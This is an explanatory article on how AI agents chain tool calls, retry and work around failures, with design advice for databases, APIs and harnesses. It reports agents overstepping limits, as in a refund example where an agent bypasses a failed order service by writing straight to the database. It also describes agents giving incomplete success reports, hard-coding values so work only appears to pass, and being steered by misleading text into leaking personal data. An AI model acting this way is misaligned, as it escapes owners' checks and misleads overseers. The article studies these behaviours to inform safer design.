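# How AI Agents Chain Tools, Retry and Work Around Obstacles, and How to Design Systems for Them

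## What happens in an agent run?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal, choosing each step from what it has seen so far. A tool is a function, command, database query or web service that a program runs at the model's request. A language model on its own only produces text, but with tools it can look up an order, run a test, edit a file or send a letter. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* identifies customer support and programming as two fields where the company's customers have found agents particularly valuable.

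Huyen, in an essay adapted from the book *AI Engineering* (2025), starts from a 1995 textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A language-model agent uses tools for both. Some tools only read, like a search engine, some write, meaning they change something, and many can do either. For example, a tool that runs SQL, the standard language for querying databases, can fetch a table or delete it, depending on the query the model writes.

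*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as a model plus a harness. The harness is an ordinary program that executes the model's tool calls, returns the results and enforces limits. A run is everything the two do between receiving a goal and stopping.

### The loop

A run starts when a person or another program gives the agent a goal. The harness puts the goal into a longer text called the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what the prompt contains for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent: standing instructions, a list of available tools, the agent's permissions, a description of the machine it is working on, and finally the user's message. Each entry in the tool list gives the tool's name, a plain-language description, and the arguments it accepts. The model does not see the code that implements the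 tool.

The harness sends the prompt to the model, which responds with either a message to the user or one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything on its own. Other software determines whether to carry out each request.

If the harness does carry out the call, it appends the result to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. In Codex, Bolin explains, each new prompt contains the entire old one with the latest call and its result added at the end. The model "observes" the result only in the sense that it produces its next response from this longer text. A run with hundreds of calls can fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. When the record grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a condensed version,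 and the model works from that version from then on.

The loop stops when the model writes a message without a tool call. It can also stop if the response hits a length limit, the model refuses, or the harness enforces a cap on steps or spending. Both caps are off by default in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, according to *How the agent loop works*. The basic loop doesn't check the closing message against the state of the world, so a run can end with "all done" whether or not the goal was reached.

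Anthropic illustrates the cycle with a small programming job, fixing the failing tests for one file. The model requests a test run, which returns three failures. It then requests the contents of the file and the tests. It edits the file, reruns the tests, and once all three pass, writes a sentence to the user. Anthropic counts four turns here, one for each response from the model. OpenAI uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the reply, so the same job would be one turn in Bolin's account. Anthropic's narrower sense is more useful for following a run. A larger job can chain dozens of calls.

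### How a failure reaches the model

When a tool call fails, the model sees only what the harness puts into the result. This is nearly always text, though Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* also allows for images and documents. If a weather service is down, the harness returns a line with the error's name and code, and can flag the result as an error. The model's understanding of the failure depends on how clear and accurate that line is.

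An agent's next step therefore depends heavily on how an error message is worded. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for developers who use a common standard for connecting models to tools, gives the example of a tool that fetches notes by name. When the model requests a note called "drafts", which does not exist, the tool returns a message that it has no such note and that the one it does have is called "welcome". Because the message includes the name of an existing note, the model can request that note instead of guessing.

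Sometimes the error message never reaches the model. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a change to the standard that has since reached final status, grew out of such a case. A flight-booking tool rejected dates in the past, and the programming editor Cursor tended to send dates in 2024 when a user gave only a day and a month. The rejection went to the program around the model, which did not pass it on. The model sent the same request three times because it had no information that would have made a different call more sensible. This is an anecdote, and the proposal gives no figures for how often it happened.

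The current version of the standard, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends that the harness pass errors from inside a tool, such as a date out of range or a failed service, to the model. It lets the harness choose whether to pass on faults in the request itself, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. So two harnesses can follow the standard and still give the same model different information about the same failure.

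### A refund, step by step

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle after-sales requests. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent must refund the order, record the refund in the order database and write to the customer.

The agent has five tools. `find_order` looks up a purchase, `refund_payment` sends money back and `send_email` sends an email. `record_refund` records a refund through the order service, a program that checks each change before it reaches the database. The last tool, `run_sql`, runs queries directly on the database. A developer added it so that the agent could answer questions about past orders, but gave it an account that can write as well as read.

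| Step | Tool call | Result returned to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_order`, with the customer's address | Order 4417, one lamp, 60 euros, payment `pay_88` |
| 2 | `refund_payment`, for `pay_88`, 60 euros | Refund `rf_31` accepted |
| 3 | `record_refund`, for order 4417, refund `rf_31` | Error: order service unavailable |
| 4 | `record_refund`, same arguments | Error: order service unavailable |
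| 5 | `run_sql`, setting the refund field of order 4417 to `rf_31` | 1 row updated |
| 6 | `send_email`, telling the customer about the refund | Sent |

The agent then reports that it has refunded the customer, recorded the refund and sent the email. All of this is true, but the shop's manager would not learn from it that something went wrong at step 3.

The six rows contain the three behaviours that set agents apart from most earlier software. One is chaining, in which the agent uses one call's result to shape the next and decides the sequence during the run. Step 2 uses the payment number returned by step 1, and steps 3 to 5 use the refund number returned by step 2. The model has to copy these numbers from one place in its prompt to another because no program variable carries them. In the shopping basket example from Model Context Protocol's guidance on tool design, the server returns a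 basket number, and the model is explicitly responsible for including it in each later call.

Step 4 is a retry, another attempt at a call that failed. The agent repeated the call unchanged, which is reasonable if the service might be back a second later. A retry can also change the arguments. If `refund_payment` had returned an error because the amount must be in cents, the agent could have retried with 6000 instead of 60.

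Step 5 is a workaround, a route to the goal other than the intended one. Agents use workarounds after refusals as well as after breakdowns. According to Anthropic, when a harness denies Claude a tool, the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The table doesn't show whether step 5 was permitted. If the shop had told the agent to use `run_sql` only for reading, the workaround was unauthorised. If nobody had set a limit, the agent broke no rule, but it still skipped every check that the order service makes, and the developer who added the tool for lookups would probably have wanted it to ask first.

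Retries and workarounds are sometimes harder to tell apart than this. Many programming agents do most of their work through a single tool that runs any command on the machine. A corrected command and a command that gets around a restriction both appear as another call to that tool, so a reviewer can only tell them apart by reading the command and knowing how the owner intended the task to be done.

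### A script and a clerk on the same job

The shop could have automated refunds without an agent. Databricks' *Agent system design patterns* calls the alternative a deterministic chain, in which the developer fixes in advance which components run, in what order and with which parameters. Anthropic calls this a workflow. Given the broken lamp, a script would do steps 1 and 2 and then hit the error. It would then do whatever the developer had written for that case, such as trying three more times and then alerting a member of staff. If the developer hadn't planned for the error, the script would crash, leaving the refund paid but unrecorded. It would not try `run_sql`, because its code doesn't include that tool.

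Databricks rates scripts as the easiest design to audit, but every new situation needs a change to the code. An agent can handle situations that nobody foresaw. In Databricks' example, a help-desk agent looks up an order, learns that the order number is invalid, and either tries again or asks the customer for the right one. On the same page, Databricks warns that developers must guard against agents making repeated or mistaken calls, which a script makes only if its author wrote them in.

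Faced with a dead order service, most clerks would try twice and then improvise, like the agent. But a clerk may know things that aren't in any tool result, such as that the system always goes down on Monday mornings, or that the database console belongs to a colleague in accounts who gets upset when other people write to it. She can also put a note on the order and finish it after lunch. The agent has only its prompt and five tools, none of which lets it wait or ask a colleague. Unless the harness can wake it up later, this run is its only chance to finish the job, and `run_sql` is available.

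### What "emergent" means here

Nobody at the shop wrote a rule telling the agent to write to the database when the order service is down. Step 5 resulted from the model's choice, the tools it had and the state of the environment at that moment, and it may not happen if any of these changes. If the service had been up, step 3 would have worked. If `run_sql` had been missing, the agent might have told the customer that the refund was complete and left the record blank, or it might have reported the problem to the shop. Another model with the same tools might have stopped after step 4. Behaviour like this can be called emergent, or more modestly "unscripted", because no developer wrote it as a rule and it results from the model, the tools and the environment together.

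Emergent behaviour can be expected, and training can shape it. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a guide for businesses, counts recovery from errors and persistence toward a goal among the things that make agents powerful. Anthropic has also trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with a handful of specific tools, such as the one that runs shell commands. It reports that Claude recovers from errors more gracefully with these tools than with custom tools that do the same thing. Such training makes some responses to failure more likely, but it doesn't specify what the agent will do about a lamp when the order service is down.

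Some cases are mixed. A developer might put "if a tool fails, try another way" into the instructions. The model then looks for an alternative because of a rule, but its choice of alternative is emergent. Habits of the model can also be mistaken for settings, especially when they are described with numbers. According to Anthropic, Claude retries a call with missing or invalid arguments two or three times, with corrections, before it apologises to the user. This is a habit, as the basic loop that Anthropic gives to developers contains no retry counter.

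Research on language models also uses "emergent" in another sense, to describe an ability that small models lack and larger ones have. Testing for this requires comparing models of different sizes, so a single run can neither establish that an ability is emergent in this sense nor rule it out. Bigger models may well be better at finding workarounds, but step 5 would count as emergent behaviour in the sense used here whatever the model's size.

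A programmer can also build retries into the harness, and those retries are not emergent. Temporal makes software that keeps long-running programs going through crashes, and its recipe *Basic agentic loop with Claude and tool calling* uses that software to handle retries for an agent built on Claude. A shop that wrapped `record_refund` this way would get a different table. The harness would repeat the call on a preset schedule, and the model would receive only the final result. If the service came back in time, that result would be a success, and the agent would have no failure to work around.

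## How does an agent use software differently from a person?

When developers designed the services that agents now call, they usually had in mind a person at a screen or a program whose author had read the documentation. They rarely wrote down their assumptions about that caller, but the designs reflect them. They assumed that an account belongs to one person who does one thing at a time, so a limit of sixty requests a minute seemed generous. They also assumed that this person works at human speed, sleeps at night, reads the error page when a request fails, and logs in again when a login expires. Database designers also assume that anyone who sends a query wants the whole answer.

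Agents don't break all of these to the same degree.

### Many calls, few messages

*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 252,557 sessions that deployed agents produced over six weeks. The agents ran in two harnesses, Claude Code for programming and OpenClaw for general chores such as messages and scheduling. Most used ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 models, so "Claude Code" here refers only to the program around the model.

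In an average Claude Code session, the agent made 52.4 tool calls and the user wrote 5.8 messages, or about nine calls per message. OpenClaw sessions were shorter, averaging 22.2 calls and 3.3 messages. A few very long sessions could account for much of the total.

The 52.4 calls came in only 23.7 responses from the model, because a model can request several calls at once. Even a single agent can therefore work in parallel, and many people run more than one. In *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, Kumari describes developers who give one agent a bug to fix, another a new feature to build and a third some existing code to check, all at the same time. At nine calls per message, one message to each agent leads to 27 calls. A service that counts requests per account will attribute all 27 to one programmer.

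Whether somebody is there to read an error depends on the kind of agent. Harnesses send the model some messages that are labelled as the user's but that no user wrote, such as reminders and scheduled wake-ups. People wrote about 75% of the messages with that label in Claude Code and 31% in OpenClaw. If a service texts a code to the owner's phone at four in the morning and asks an OpenClaw agent for it, the owner is probably asleep and can't pass it on.

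Some automated traffic still follows people's daily rhythm. Akamai, which delivers web pages for other sites, can see when requests arrive. Lester (2025), in *AI Pulse*, plotted hourly traffic from fetchers, programs that retrieve a web page when someone asks a chatbot a question. Requests from ChatGPT's and Perplexity's fetchers dropped at night in most regions. Requests from Claude's fetcher didn't, which went against Lester's hypothesis. Lester treats agents as a separate category and doesn't plot their hourly traffic, so they may or may not follow the same daily rhythm. Within a single task, agents certainly don't work at a human pace, and databases are the first systems affected.

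### Querying as a way of finding out

A person who queries a company's sales table usually knows that the table exists and roughly what is in it. An agent has to find this out, mainly by sending more queries. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) use the term "agentic speculation" for the large volume of exploratory queries an agent sends to learn what data there is and try out partial answers. The group, at the University of California, Berkeley, ran two case studies to examine this load.

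The first test ran GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on BIRD, a benchmark of plain-language questions that a model must translate into SQL. In one version, several agents attempted each question independently and another agent picked one of their solutions. In the other, a single agent kept sending queries until it judged its answer good enough. Across both versions, success rates rose by 14 to 70% as the number of requests increased. The extra queries therefore help the agent's owner, though they may look wasteful to a database administrator. Both models were small even when the study appeared, and a stronger model that is usually right the first time would gain less from extra attempts.

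Liu and colleagues then measured how much of the work was repeated. Before a database runs a query, it makes a plan with steps such as reading a table, keeping only certain rows and joining the result to a second table. Any connected part of the plan is a sub-plan. They compared the sub-plans from 50 independent attempts by GPT-4o-mini at each question. Distinct sub-plans often made up less than 10 to 20% of the total, so the database would do the same piece of work at least five times on average. The test favours overlap because each set of 50 attempts came from one model answering one question. Agents working for different people on different questions would share less, but the study doesn't measure by how much.

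The second case study was closer to office work. An agent built on OpenAI's o3 model had to combine information from two separate databases, for example by cleaning customer records in one and matching them to user activity in the other. The agent attempted each of 22 tasks twice, which gave 44 traces. About half ended in a correct answer. The researchers labelled every action by hand, then collected another 44 traces with hints from human experts in the prompt, such as which column held the relevant information.

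| Purpose of the query | Average per trace, no hints | Average per trace, with hints | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what tables there are | 3.44 | 2.95 | −14.2% |
| Looking into particular columns | 3.56 | 2.57 | −27.7% |
| Trying out a piece of the answer | 4.28 | 2.71 | −36.6% |
| Trying the whole answer | 1.26 | 1.05 | −16.6% |
| Total | 12.67 | 10.38 | −18.1% |

The agent attempted the whole answer in only about one query in ten, and more than half of its queries were exploration. It mostly explored first, but kept returning to exploration throughout the run. Not every query therefore needs a complete answer. An agent checking what a column looks like needs five rows, so a database that reads five million to be exact does unnecessary work.

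The hints reduced the number of queries modestly. Liu and colleagues write of reductions above 20%, depending on the phase, but the total fell by 18.1%, from 12.67 queries to 10.38. Some of the larger drops in individual activities may reflect labelling, because the four activities add up to nearly all the queries without hints but only 9.28 of 10.38 with them, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also gives no success rate for the runs with hints, so we don't know whether the agents were right more often.

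### The proposed database

Liu and colleagues use these observations to sketch a database designed for agents. The agent would send a "probe", which consists of one or more queries and a brief, instead of a bare query. The brief is a plain-language note on what the agent is trying to learn, whether it is still exploring, how exact the answer must be and which queries matter most. Suppose an agent needs a rough comparison of a chain's stores on the American west and east coasts. It could ask for statistics on any two states from each coast, and the database would pick the states that take the least computation.

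Software inside the database, partly built on language models, would read the brief and do just enough work for the agent to take its next step. Judging how much is enough is difficult. If the answer is too rough, the agent asks follow-up questions and the total work increases.

The database would also return information that the agent didn't request. Suppose an agent looks for customers in "CA", but the table uses "California". An ordinary database correctly returns zero rows, and the agent has to guess whether there are no customers there or its query is wrong. The proposed database would add a note that the table spells out state names. Before running a query that needs a lot of resources, it could estimate how much the query would use and suggest starting with California instead of the whole country. It could also offer the result of a similar query that another agent had just sent.

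That last idea is one of several for sharing work. Database researchers have studied how to run overlapping queries together since at least the 1980s, and these techniques are more attractive now because agents repeat one another's work. Liu and colleagues would add a memory where agents record what they have learned, such as the date range each table covers, so that later agents don't have to rediscover it. They admit that this memory can become outdated. If it lists three tables with sales data and someone then adds a fourth, the next agent to rely on the list will get total sales wrong. Shared answers can also leak information from one user to another. The plan also includes lightweight, isolated copies of the data on which agents can try out changes.

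This is a research agenda, and the system was not built in the study. The hints tested were notes that human experts wrote in advance, and even these saved only 2.3 queries per task. A database would have to generate its own hints, probably by running a language model for each probe. Whether they are worth generating depends on how much time and computing power the queries take.

Giurgiu and Nidd (2025) of IBM Research reach a similar diagnosis in *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads*. They point out that database engineers tune their systems either for long analytical queries or for frequent small transactions, and that a burst of tiny exploratory queries, each touching a different table, fits neither pattern. Hundreds of agents asking at once which tables exist could queue for the database's catalogue. Ordinary caches don't help much, because they match the text of a query, and two agents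 rarely phrase the same request identically. Giurgiu and Nidd propose a shared cache that matches by meaning. This is also a vision paper, with no measurements of the proposed system.

### What the load looks like on a platform

GitHub, where programmers store code and combine their changes, has published some of the most detailed figures on load. Kumari reports that in September 2026, developers and agents were uploading changes to it at a rate of 3.35 billion a month, 4.9 times the rate a year earlier. Automated tests and security scanners then fetch the code, and according to GitHub, a single upload can lead to thousands of further reads. The company added four million processor cores during 2026 to keep up.

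It is harder to tell how much of this comes from agents. Xataka's *GitHub ha tenido que hacer algo a gran escala* reports GitHub's figures and some of their limitations. In September, more than 40% of pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. This counts only agents that GitHub could detect. New projects with configuration files for agents had eight times as many commits (saved sets of changes) as those without, but agents may not be the cause, because people who set them up may be starting bigger projects.

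The commit totals also almost certainly don't all measure the same thing. GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September, while Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* reports 1.4 billion in April and 2.9 billion as of August. Xataka gives 34.3 billion for the twelve months to September, but even if every month before April had matched April and every month from May to July had matched August, the total would be less than 29 billion. The growth is clear, but the year-on-year figure for uploads is a safer measure of it than a comparison of August with September, because it comes from a single GitHub report.

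On 17 August 2026 several of GitHub's services went down for nearly eight hours. Traffic had reached a new peak, and a critical component in one data centre failed to scale with it. GitHub admitted that it had not added capacity early enough and, as Xataka notes, did not directly blame agents. As one remedy, Engadget reports, GitHub is putting limits and budgets on how often its own services may repeat failed requests to each other. This is meant to prevent "retry storms", in which repeated requests keep an overloaded service from recovering. An agent that repeats a failed call adds to any retries already happening behind the interface.

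Few sites are under this kind of pressure. Akamai found that AI bots made up only 1 to 1.5% of all bot traffic on American retailers' websites. Fastly, another delivery network, saw AI requests grow by about 30% from January to May 2026, roughly 6.5 times as fast as human traffic, but that figure includes crawlers, which collect text to train models and have no user waiting. The shop with the broken lamp probably doesn't need to buy servers, though it may have to redesign its refund tools because of what one agent can do with them.

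### What services change

Conflicts between agents and services are most visible in rate limits. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu* reports that Peter Steinberger, who founded OpenClaw, complained in the spring of 2026 that his project kept hitting GitHub's API limits and that the system wasn't designed for agents. A fixed limit per account treats a customer with ten useful agents the same as an attacker. Nordic APIs' *How AI Agents Are Changing API Rate Limit Approaches* recommends limits that adapt to each caller's past behaviour and allow short bursts. This is trade advice without measurements, and an agent starting an unfamiliar task may look suspicious because it has no matching history.

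*Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents* (Gaikwad, 2026) gives a longer list of changes. HTTP is the protocol that browsers and most web services use, and an API is the interface through which one program calls another. The document is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can post, dated 30 June 2026. It is an informational proposal by a single independent author, not a standard, and most of its recommendations are based on reasoning about how agents work.

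Gaikwad suggests that usage limits count something closer to the real load than the number of requests, such as the size of responses or a unit of cost that the provider defines. The provider should document the unit so that an agent can track what it has left. A service could also set a limit for each agent, so that a runaway agent would use up its own allowance without locking out its owner's other agents. A limit per task would cap everything that one goal sets off, but every call in the run would need to carry the same label. Gaikwad recommends that services accept such a label, though mainly so that operators can reconstruct afterwards what an agent did.

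#### Errors and waiting times

Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, offers machine-readable errors. Its ordinary error page for a visitor who sends too many requests contains 14,252 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and providers bill for. Nearly all of that is layout for a browser. Since March 2026 an agent can request a compact version of 221 or 256 tokens, depending on the format. It has fields for whether a retry makes sense, how many seconds to wait, and whether the site's owner has to fix something first. The agent has to request this version explicitly, so a harness that accepts any format still gets the browser page.

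Cloudflare's *Retry-After HTTP header for retryable 1xxx errors* (2026) lists the waiting times, from 5 seconds for too many redirects to 120 seconds for a broken tunnel to the site's server. In April Cloudflare (2026) extended the compact format to ten more error codes, which cover cases where it can't reach the server behind a site or understand its response. Cloudflare has published how much smaller the new errors are, but not whether agents that receive them make fewer pointless calls.

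Gaikwad recommends fields like these because models follow advice such as "try again later" unevenly. But a field only solves that problem if the harness reads it and does the waiting. If the harness just passes the error on, the model still has to interpret `retryable: false` as text. The signals must also be consistent. Cloudflare tells agents in its table of error categories not to retry when the lookup of a site's address fails, yet its list of waiting times gives a 120-second wait for a lookup error.

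#### Responses that fit the task

Every result stays in the agent's prompt, so Gaikwad recommends small pages of results by default and a setting for concise or detailed answers. Gaikwad also recommends including a link to the next page, because agents are unreliable at working out its address. If a person would refer to something by name, the service should accept that name and not require an internal number that the agent can't know.

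Companies often generate an agent's tools automatically, one for each function of an existing API, so the agent has to combine several to complete a job. Gaikwad prefers fewer operations that each complete a unit of work, provided that the steps are common and safe and that partial failures stay visible. In the refund example, a single operation that returned the money and recorded the refund would have let the order service's developers handle the outage in one place, and the agent would not have been left with a refund number it couldn't record. The draft also recommends that writes be safe to repeat.

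#### Knowing who is calling

A service can set limits per agent only if it can tell agents apart. Many can't, because an agent often logs in with its owner's password or key, so the logs record everything it does as the owner's activity. Gaikwad leaves the mechanism to other proposals but describes them as moving toward credentials that cover only what the task needs, expire quickly, and record the agent separately from the person it acts for. When a credential expires, a person can just log in again, but an unattended agent stops partway through the job unless it has some way to renew its access.

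### Will better models cope with bad interfaces?

Some developers doubt that this work will be worth doing for long. Willis presents their case in *AI Agents Are Your API's Biggest Consumer* before arguing against it. They argue that models read documentation, experiment and adapt. In Willis's hypothetical example, an API reports half of its errors through status codes and hides the other half inside responses marked as successful. An agent writes code that checks the status codes, sees it fail, overcorrects, breaks something else, and gets it right on the third try. In their view, agents will need fewer tries as models improve, so a tidy interface will matter less.

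Part of this is already happening. Min and colleagues collected moments at which a deployed agent had gone wrong, had nine leading models of mid-2026 write the next step, and used a panel of three models to grade the results. On average, 67.9% of responses passed when the next tool call only had to be well formed, but only 8.1% passed when the model first had to check something. When an equivalent request was already pending, 13.3% of responses took account of it. Because the test used only moments where another agent had failed, these figures don't show how often the mistakes happen in ordinary use. Still, the gap suggests that models will learn to handle confusing argument formats well before they stop sending redundant calls.

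The Berkeley experiment adds a reason to doubt that intelligence alone will close the gap. The agent spent many of its queries on details specific to one company's data, such as whether it writes "CA" or "California". A model can't work these out by reasoning, so it has to look them up or be told. But agents given expert hints still sent more than ten queries per task. Better interfaces therefore remove some of the exploration but not most of it, at least for o3, which is well behind current models. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a newer model.

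How much the savings matter depends on volume and on who pays. Two unnecessary queries from a single agent cost its owner almost nothing. But most agents start each session with no memory of the last one, so they repeat the same discoveries and mistakes. Willis's coding agent blamed an oddly named parameter for unrelated bugs, changed it, found that this fixed nothing, and did the same in later sessions. Notes that persist between sessions would help, but someone has to create them and keep them up to date.

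Bulky responses add up in a similar way. Suppose Cloudflare's browser error page arrives early in a session and the model responds twenty more times. If the harness passes the page on unedited, the model processes it each time, for a total of about 285,000 tokens, compared with about 4,400 for the compact version. Providers usually charge less for text they have just processed, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count, but the page also takes up space the agent needs for its task. At 14,252 tokens, it would fill more than a fifth of the average prompt at the end of a Claude Code session.

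Willis is also unhappy with how agents cope. After a few failures, an agent may switch to another library, redesign a component that was fine, or hard-code values so that the result only appears to work. A model's ability to cope with bad interfaces is therefore not entirely good, because some of its coping consists of workarounds that nobody asked for. The provider of a confusing API may never hear about the problem, because the agent stops using the API without reporting it.

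The optimists have a stronger case with interfaces that are plain but conventional. Models have seen address patterns like `/api/v2/users/{id}` many times in training and handle them easily, but they have to learn an original scheme, however clever, again in every session. So a provider whose API is already consistent and well documented for people has less to change. Gaikwad acknowledges that several items on the draft's list are ordinary good practice.

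## How do agents chain tools, and what goes wrong along the chain?

The refund agent could work out from the tool descriptions, without being told, that it should call `find_order` before `refund_payment`. It still needed a payment number, and it could check which of the listed tools returns one.

Some dependencies are harder to see. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on seven simulated applications, including a chat program, a shop and a stock-trading service. To send a chat message, an agent may first have to switch on a network accelerator, look up the recipient's ID, lift a block on the contact and obtain a privilege. The agent can copy the ID into the next call, but the other requirements are conditions in the application. An agent that doesn't check them learns about them from an error, if at all.

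### In sequence, in parallel or in a program

A sequential chain is the basic loop with one call per response. This is slow, but the agent can base each choice on everything that has happened so far.

An agent makes parallel calls in a single response, so none can use another's result. Once `refund_payment` has returned a refund number, the refund agent could record the refund and email the customer in parallel. The email would then go out even if recording the refund failed.

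The model can also write a short program that calls the tools and passes values between the calls in variables. The harness runs the program and returns only its printed output to the model.

Agents commonly make a few tool calls in parallel. *IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) contains 1,170 runs in which agents search the scientific literature and develop research ideas. Messages that called tools contained 3.27 calls on average, with a median of 3 and a maximum of 13. Almost 88% of all calls searched for or read material, which is easy to do in parallel because reading changes nothing. Guo generated these runs as training data, nearly all with the same harness and tools, so they don't show what agents do in ordinary use. Min and colleagues analysed deployed Claude Code sessions, which averaged about 2.2 calls per response.

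A model can fail to issue every call in a very large batch. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to make many independent calls at once. It issued the full set every time up to 70 calls, three-quarters of the time at 72, and never at 100. When it wrote a program instead, it made all 100 calls. GPT-5.6 Sol issued all 100 without a program.

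### The arithmetic of length

If a chain has *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. For 20 steps at 95% this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

If each step gets one retry, and the retry is independent of the first attempt, a step fails only when both attempts fail. The probability of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so the 20-step chain succeeds about 95% of the time (0.9975²⁰).

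Retrying helps much less if some failures are persistent, such as a denied permission or a misunderstanding that the model will repeat. Suppose half the failures are persistent, and a retry fixes each of the others with the usual 95% probability. Each step then succeeds about 97.4% of the time, and the whole chain about 59%. If every failure is persistent, the chain's success rate stays at 36%.

Retries are rarely independent, because the same model makes the second attempt from almost the same prompt. Patel and colleagues found that when GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini wrote programs, they typed a backslash and the letter n where a line break belonged, although the instructions warned against it. Any program longer than one line then crashed. The study didn't test retries, but a model that makes this mistake in program after program would probably make it again.

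A retry also needs something to trigger it. If `find_order` returns the wrong customer's order, every later call can succeed, and the agent refunds the wrong person without any call returning an error.

But an agent can still solve a task after a failed call. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 174 tasks in a simulated software company. Some agents had only typed tools, which are separate functions with declared arguments. They made a median of 14 calls per task, and 93.3% of their calls succeeded, so the formula predicts that about 38% of tasks would contain no failed call. These agents fully solved only about 25% of the tasks. Other agents had only a shell, a tool that runs any command. The formula predicts about 35% for them, but they solved 48 to 51%.

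So the formula underestimates how often the shell agents succeeded and overestimates how often the agents with typed tools did. The shell agents probably recovered from some failed calls, and these failures may also have clustered in a few difficult tasks. The agents with typed tools must have failed some tasks in which every call worked.

### Failures after successful calls

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks using 36 real servers, with genuine rate limits and error codes. Each task offered 6 to 37 tools, of which 2 to 8 were necessary, and the instructions never named a tool. The reference solutions averaged 9.8 tool calls.

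Meta's Muse Spark came first with 82.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 79.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with 40.2%. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, a ten-step chain would succeed only about 60% of the time, so the best models seem to be more than 95% reliable per step. But the pass mark is lenient, because a language model checked each answer against a list of facts and 75% of the list was enough to pass.

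Bandi and colleagues also used an automated diagnosis to assign a main cause to each of about 6,900 failures.

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Stopped too early | 18.7% |
| Misunderstood the task | 15.1% |
| Combined the results wrongly | 12.0% |
| Never called a tool | 10.5% |
| Failed to recover from an error | 10.3% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 9.0% |
| Misread a result | 7.6% |
| Sent malformed arguments | 6.9% |
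| Invented facts | 4.1% |
| Made a logical error | 4.1% |
| Violated a constraint | 1.7% |

Malformed arguments, which typed tools are good at preventing, account for only one failure in fourteen. The causes of failure also shift between model generations. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped too early in 36.3% of its failures and Opus 4.7 in only 3.8%, but the share involving wrongly combined results rose from 8.7% to 25.0%. Opus 4.7 had fewer failures in total, so part of that rise is due to other causes shrinking. Even so, a harness that only checks whether calls succeed would miss most of what now goes wrong.

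### Acting without looking

Li and colleagues graded the state the agent left behind instead of its answer. A run succeeded only if the agent made every required change and altered nothing else. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded in 55.3% of runs, while three human volunteers who called the same tools from a command line succeeded in 93.6%. Gemini made 85.8% of the required changes, so many of its failed runs were nearly right. The test had only 47 tasks, and models have improved since, but the kind of mistake is still useful to know about.

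The most common failure was assuming that the application started out empty. In one case, the shopping cart already contained a banana from an earlier session, and the agent bought it along with the items it was supposed to buy. Checking the cart first would have taken one call. The refund agent would make the same mistake if it issued a refund without checking whether a colleague had already refunded the lamp that morning.

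Li and colleagues also varied the number of irrelevant tools for four models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 got markedly worse as the list grew to about 300, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 mostly maintained their performance. A long list still uses many tokens. The descriptions took up about 30,000, and a typical run sent them to the model 12 times.

### Two permissions that add up to a leak

A chain of tool calls can also cause harm when the agent completes its task, even if the owner allowed every call.

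The shop lets its agent read orders and send email. Suppose a man writes in and asks where his ex-wife's last order was delivered. The agent looks up the address with `find_order` and sends it to him with `send_email`. Both calls are within the agent's permissions, but together they leak the address. Removing either tool would prevent the leak, but the agent needs both for refunds.

In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) write that ordinary permissions determine whether an agent may call a tool, but not which values it may put into the arguments, for what purpose, or to whom those values may go. Written instructions help only partly. In a small test with invented customer profiles, misleading text told models to include personal details in a tool call, and they did so in 66.7% of cases under the most lenient of four privacy policies and in 26.7% under the strictest.

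An agent can leak sensitive information even when the request is ordinary and no single record is sensitive. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare an expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card that identifies the guest as a competitor's recruiter, and a search about non-compete agreements. It concludes that the employee may be looking for a new job and includes this in the report, which goes to the employee's manager.

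Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 cases like this, in which no single result revealed the secret but two or more together did. Intelligence services have long known this problem as the mosaic effect, where harmless pieces of information combine to reveal something classified. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the secret in 88.6%, which shows that they made little distinction between what they could infer and what the task needed. The cases are synthetic and each contains a secret to find, so the 88.6% figure doesn't show how often this happens at work.

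### Rules that follow the data

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concludes that limits must apply to whole workflows and to derived information as well as to individual calls. The harness can enforce such limits by recording where each value came from and checking the arguments of every call before it runs. A rule might allow a delivery address to reach only the courier and the customer who placed the order.

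As a simpler first step, the shop's harness could fill in the recipient of `send_email` from the order the agent is working on, so that the model never chooses it. The agent then couldn't reply to the ex-husband while it has her order open. But if it reads her order and then goes back to his, it could still send him her address, because the model writes the text of the email. To prevent that, the harness has to check the content too.

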